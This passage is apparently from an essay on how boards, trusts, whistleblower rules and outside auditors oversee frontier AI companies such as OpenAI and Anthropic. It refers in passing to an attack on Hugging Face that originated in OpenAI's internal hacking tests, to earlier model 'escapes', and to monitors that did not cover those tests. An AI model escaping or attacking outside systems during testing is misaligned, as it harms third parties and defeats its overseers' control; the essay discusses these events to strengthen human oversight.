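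The attorneys general of California and Delaware conditionally agreed not to oppose this change. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the foundation's board rather than the company's. It can halt a release even if the model meets all of OpenAI's own safety thresholds, and the company must give it "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. On these matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. BP's board, by contrast, had framed its chief executive's safety limit in terms of shareholder value.

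The committee's right to information is weaker. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings and receives whatever safety information the company's board receives. If executives don't tell that board about a problem, he won't learn of it this way. The foundation can also ask for access to OpenAI's staff, research and models, and the foundation's board makes the final decision on what it reasonably needs. The foundation could use this access to get information without relying on executives.

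Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers who criticized OpenAI's restructuring, found no public evidence that the OpenAI foundation employed anyone to support its safety committee, whose members are part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the foundation and the company, testified in the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to describe the foundation's oversight role. Still, if he sees the foundation mainly as a source of grants, he is unlikely to hire inspectors for it.

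The foundation's board could also weaken the committee, though it must notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority. When Not For Private Gain wrote its report, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

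In September 2026, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on human feedback. He joined the committee and observes the company's board without a vote. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a condition that gave OpenAI a year to have at least two foundation directors who don't serve on the company's board, and Christiano's appointment seems to satisfy it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He will probably be harder for executives to reassure than BP's directors were.

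Kolter's May 2026 testimony is the best evidence that the committee uses its powers. He said under oath that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. But he was describing his own committee, and the public doesn't know which models it delayed or for how long. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that the delays mattered little to them.

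The committee's role in the decisions of summer 2026 is much less clear. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, but outsiders don't know whether anyone had told it about the earlier escapes, or whether it had any say in restarting the tests on July 7. The committee has explicit power to halt releases, but the attack came from a test. Its approval right seems broad enough to cover testing too, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract that defines that right. The committee's role in withholding GPT-6.1 Astra is also unclear.

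### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its shares began trading on November 19, 2026. It divides control between its seven founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, sets out five classes of shares.

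| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
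| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes most directors | No |

As Zinner explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), Anthropic's trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote elects the other three, so the founders' share of that vote decides those three by itself. Filling one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. If that approval must come from outside the trust, the trustees can be sure of filling only three seats on their own.

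The trustees choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms. They must notify the board's nominating committee before appointing a new trustee. Nasdaq usually requires independent directors on such a committee, but exempts companies controlled by a single holder or group. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story from October 2026, reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee. Amodei therefore learns in advance who will help choose the majority of the board that oversees her, which gives her time to object, though she can't veto the appointment.

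The trust hasn't always used its power. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston noted that Anthropic announced on April 14, 2026, that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board. One of them resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that his seat was still empty in early October. The trust's appointees then held three of the six filled seats, and the charter at that time normally let the chief executive break a tie. The trust had let its majority lapse within weeks by not filling a seat, without anyone overruling it.

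Anthropic's trustees cannot block a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the company's filing gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust gets advance notice of certain major actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. That notice could help it resist a takeover, but it wouldn't alert trustees to a bad test result. If they heard about one, they could replace directors, who could then replace the chief executive, but the model might already be on sale by then. The threat of replacement could work faster if executives believed it.

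Anthropic's directors could intervene sooner, but the company's prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit mandate for the company to defer to the board on such questions. In October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's experience is relevant because drug companies have to show regulators that a product is safe before selling it.

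In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees in October as the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They are well qualified to choose directors, but they would probably need expert help to judge whether a safety report was sound.

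### Who can override the trust, and what the listing changed

For years outsiders couldn't tell how secure Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, under terms Anthropic hadn't published. Mowshowitz read the company's October filing and concluded that the founders and employees together can still overrule the trust.

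Employees could either weaken or strengthen oversight of executives. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used their informal power to bring back a chief executive whom the board had dismissed. Anthropic's employees have a formal vote, and they too might side with a popular founder against trustees they have never met. But many employees at both companies reportedly feared in November that executives would put profits ahead of safety. If Anthropic's employees shared that fear during a dispute, they might not vote with the founders.

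Outside investors have less formal power over Anthropic than they did when it was private. Before the listing, preferred shareholders elected one director. That seat now depends on the general vote, which the founders control. Anthropic warned buyers of its public shares that they generally can't affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote."

Investors still have some influence through the courts. Delaware law allows those with at least $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation to sue if its directors fail to balance profit, the public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. At Anthropic's closing price of $88.91 on November 20, that is about 22,500 shares. An investor could argue that the directors had neglected either safety or profit. People harmed by a model can't bring this kind of case unless they own enough shares.

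The listing also raised about $117 billion, according to Zinner. About $71 billion of Anthropic's commitments, mostly for computing, fall due in the year after September 30. With that much cash, the company could survive a delayed model more easily than before. But it has about $900 billion of commitments over a longer period, so it can't postpone revenue indefinitely.

Google, Meta and SpaceX have simpler arrangements. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of votes in its parent company, Alphabet, whose *Certificate of Incorporation* gives them special treatment. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta, as does Elon Musk at SpaceX, which took over his AI company xAI in 2026. All three boards can dismiss the chief executive, but at Meta and SpaceX the chief executive can replace the directors. None of the three appears to have an outside body that can stop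 a release or appoint most of the board, so the weaknesses of OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust look less serious by comparison.

### Should founders have control?

The Information reported in August that the extra votes for Anthropic's founders were meant to insulate them from outside shareholder pressure (*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). In its filing, Anthropic described the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." Legal scholars have given a better reason for founder control than this kind of claim, which is easy to make.

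Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani argued in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016) that founders sometimes see value in a plan that they can't prove to investors. A founder whom investors can dismiss might have to abandon a good plan before it pays off. The argument applies well to safety. If a four-week delay costs $200 million and cuts the risk of disaster by 0.3 percentage points, investors can easily see the cost, but no one can show them the reduction in risk. A founder who can't lose a vote can order the delay anyway. Dario Amodei paused the release of new advanced models eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when many chief executives would have been anxious to please new shareholders.

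Founder control doesn't seem to have hurt investors much, at least in technology companies. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter of the University of Florida on companies that have gone public since 1980. Technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But share prices are a poor measure of safety, and founder control may not have caused the difference in returns, since founders of the most promising companies are best able to insist on keeping control.

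In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued against lasting founder control. The best person to lead a company when it goes public may not be the best twenty years later, because both the business and the founder will have changed. Founders may also keep control after selling most of their shares, and then they bear little of the losses from their mistakes. Bebchuk and Kastiel wanted dual-class structures to expire after a fixed period unless the other shareholders voted to extend them.

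The founders' share at Anthropic has no fixed end date, but it lapses once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. A majority of the remaining founders decides how to vote it, so if only three were left, two people could control 50.1% of the general vote. If the founders can't agree, the votes follow those of the Class A shareholders.

Bebchuk and Kastiel's point about selling shares is less worrying for safety than for investors, because a founder with a smaller stake has less reason to rush a release. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the November 20 price. A 10% fall after a cancelled release would cost each of them $2.1 billion on paper. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, after which the same fall would cost each about $430 million.

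A more serious objection is that the pressure may come from the founders themselves, in which case protecting them from shareholders does not reduce it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that its core plan is to use AI to speed up its own research, and that its business will lose to rivals if that plan fails. The founders have also spent years arguing that Anthropic should stay at the frontier, which is a reason to expect momentum pressure when the evidence starts to count against that position.

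The trust is supposed to check the founders, but some scholars distrust that arrangement too. Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School and Idan Reiter wrote a paper, described in Fortune, on the dangers of letting guardians of a mission override investors. By Fortune's count, only three companies have tried this: OpenAI, Anthropic, and Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board sued its owner, Unilever, over ice cream sales in Israeli-occupied territory. Three cases are too few to show much, and investors and the public may disagree about which outcomes are failures. If a trust stopped a profitable but dangerous release, for example, investors might consider that a failure even though it protected the public.

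Founder control is a good defence against shareholders but a weak one against the founders' own mistakes. Anthropic's trust could partly make up for this weakness if it kept its seats filled and got its own information about safety. Unlike Anthropic's trust, OpenAI's committee already has the power to stop a release that the chief executive wants.

### Getting warnings past management

An employee who thinks executives are ignoring a danger can go to the directors, the government or the public. Until May 2024, OpenAI made each route riskier by asking departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it. The next month, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which called for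 an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts.

As passed, SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer can't punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. They don't have to share a report with an officer or director whom the employee accuses.

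The quarterly rule matters because warnings can reach directors without each level of management passing them on. But it probably wouldn't have changed much in July. The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring emailed executives, while the rule covers reports made through the anonymous channel. They also may not have held jobs that the law protects. It is doubtful that missing monitors would have counted as a catastrophic danger before anything had gone wrong. Quarterly reports are also too slow for an incident that develops over days, so someone would need the authority to call the directors at once.

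Warning the board isn't always enough either. The Reuters sources quoted earlier said staff had warned OpenAI's executives and board about security for years. Others give up on raising concerns internally. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) mentions Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September to draw attention to what he considered irresponsible AI development. A public resignation is hard to ignore, but it leaves the company without someone who was willing to object.

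Companies could also have their safety staff report directly to the board, as banks do with risk officers. Federal Reserve rules require a large bank's chief risk officer to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, so executives can't decide alone what the committee hears about risk. This protection depends on the job being filled. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022, and it collapsed in March 2023.

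At OpenAI, a small change would achieve much of this. The internal Safety Advisory Group could send its report on a model, with any staff objections, to Kolter's committee and Altman at the same time. At Anthropic, the colleagues who look for weaknesses in a draft risk report could likewise report to the board's safety and risk committee. In the 2024 version of its framework, Anthropic already promised a way to take complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a director. But complaints are rarer than releases, and a director who hears from safety staff only when something has gone wrong will find it hard to judge how serious the problem is.

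### Outside auditors

Directors who doubt what executives tell them about the company's finances can ask an outside auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a similar system for AI safety. Auditors would check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and industry standards.

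The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly examine a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice. Their near-term goal for the leading companies is the second level, where auditors use more confidential information and examine the whole organization. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

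An audit's scope matters as much as its thoroughness. BP's independent monitor covered five refineries, so the Deepwater Horizon was outside its remit. Similarly, a thorough audit of the models OpenAI sold to the public could have missed the Hugging Face attack, which came from internal tests. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use, security and how companies make safety decisions. Auditors would see records of those decisions, interview staff, and look at how the company divides its computing power. With that access, an auditor in June might have noticed that OpenAI's monitors didn't cover its hacking tests. An auditor who visited once a year probably wouldn't have been there in June, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues propose continuous automated checks and extra reviews after serious incidents.

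Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of this from the public, since a detailed account of a safeguard can help someone get past it. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors publish a shortened report and give the full one to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. This arrangement would have helped with METR's redacted review of Anthropic. It would help directors even more, by giving them a full account of the company's safety from someone who doesn't work for the chief executive.

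Payment is a harder problem because the company being audited usually pays, so an auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the client. With only a handful of frontier companies to audit, losing one could cost an auditor a large part of its income. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. Congress responded by requiring a listed company's independent directors, rather than its managers, to hire the financial auditor, and by creating a board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar inspector for AI auditors, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Several of them work for groups that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so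 they know the practical difficulties but may also benefit if demand for audits grows.

The best evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report comes from an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013). Half the plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors, as usual. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited later polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Rechecking also works better for smoke, which someone can measure again the next day, than for a judgment about whether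 a model is safe.

Some AI assessors avoid a financial conflict of interest by refusing payment from the companies they assess, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did. But OpenAI invited those investigators and controlled how long they stayed. An unpaid assessor who needs a company's invitation still has a reason to avoid offending it. Donations also may not pay for continuous audits of every leading company.

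Most outside audits of AI safety have been voluntary. California's legislature removed a requirement for yearly audits from SB 53 before passing it. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to working with outside testers, but the narrower *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53, says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input". OpenAI can face penalties under SB 53 for violating the narrower framework.

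The federal government has asked for more, but still on a voluntary basis. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

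The White House announced these dates on December 3, giving the companies four weeks to choose an auditor. The standards for internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the companies may have to agree on what the auditor will examine before the standards define good controls. A company in a hurry could hire a firm it already knows and give it a narrow task. The deadline may still be useful because it makes companies hire auditors when they might otherwise have delayed, and they can revise the contracts once the standards exist. It would help if independent directors signed those contracts and received the full reports. At OpenAI, the obvious choice is Kolter's committee, which has the power to act on a bad report but seems to lack the staff to produce such reports itself.
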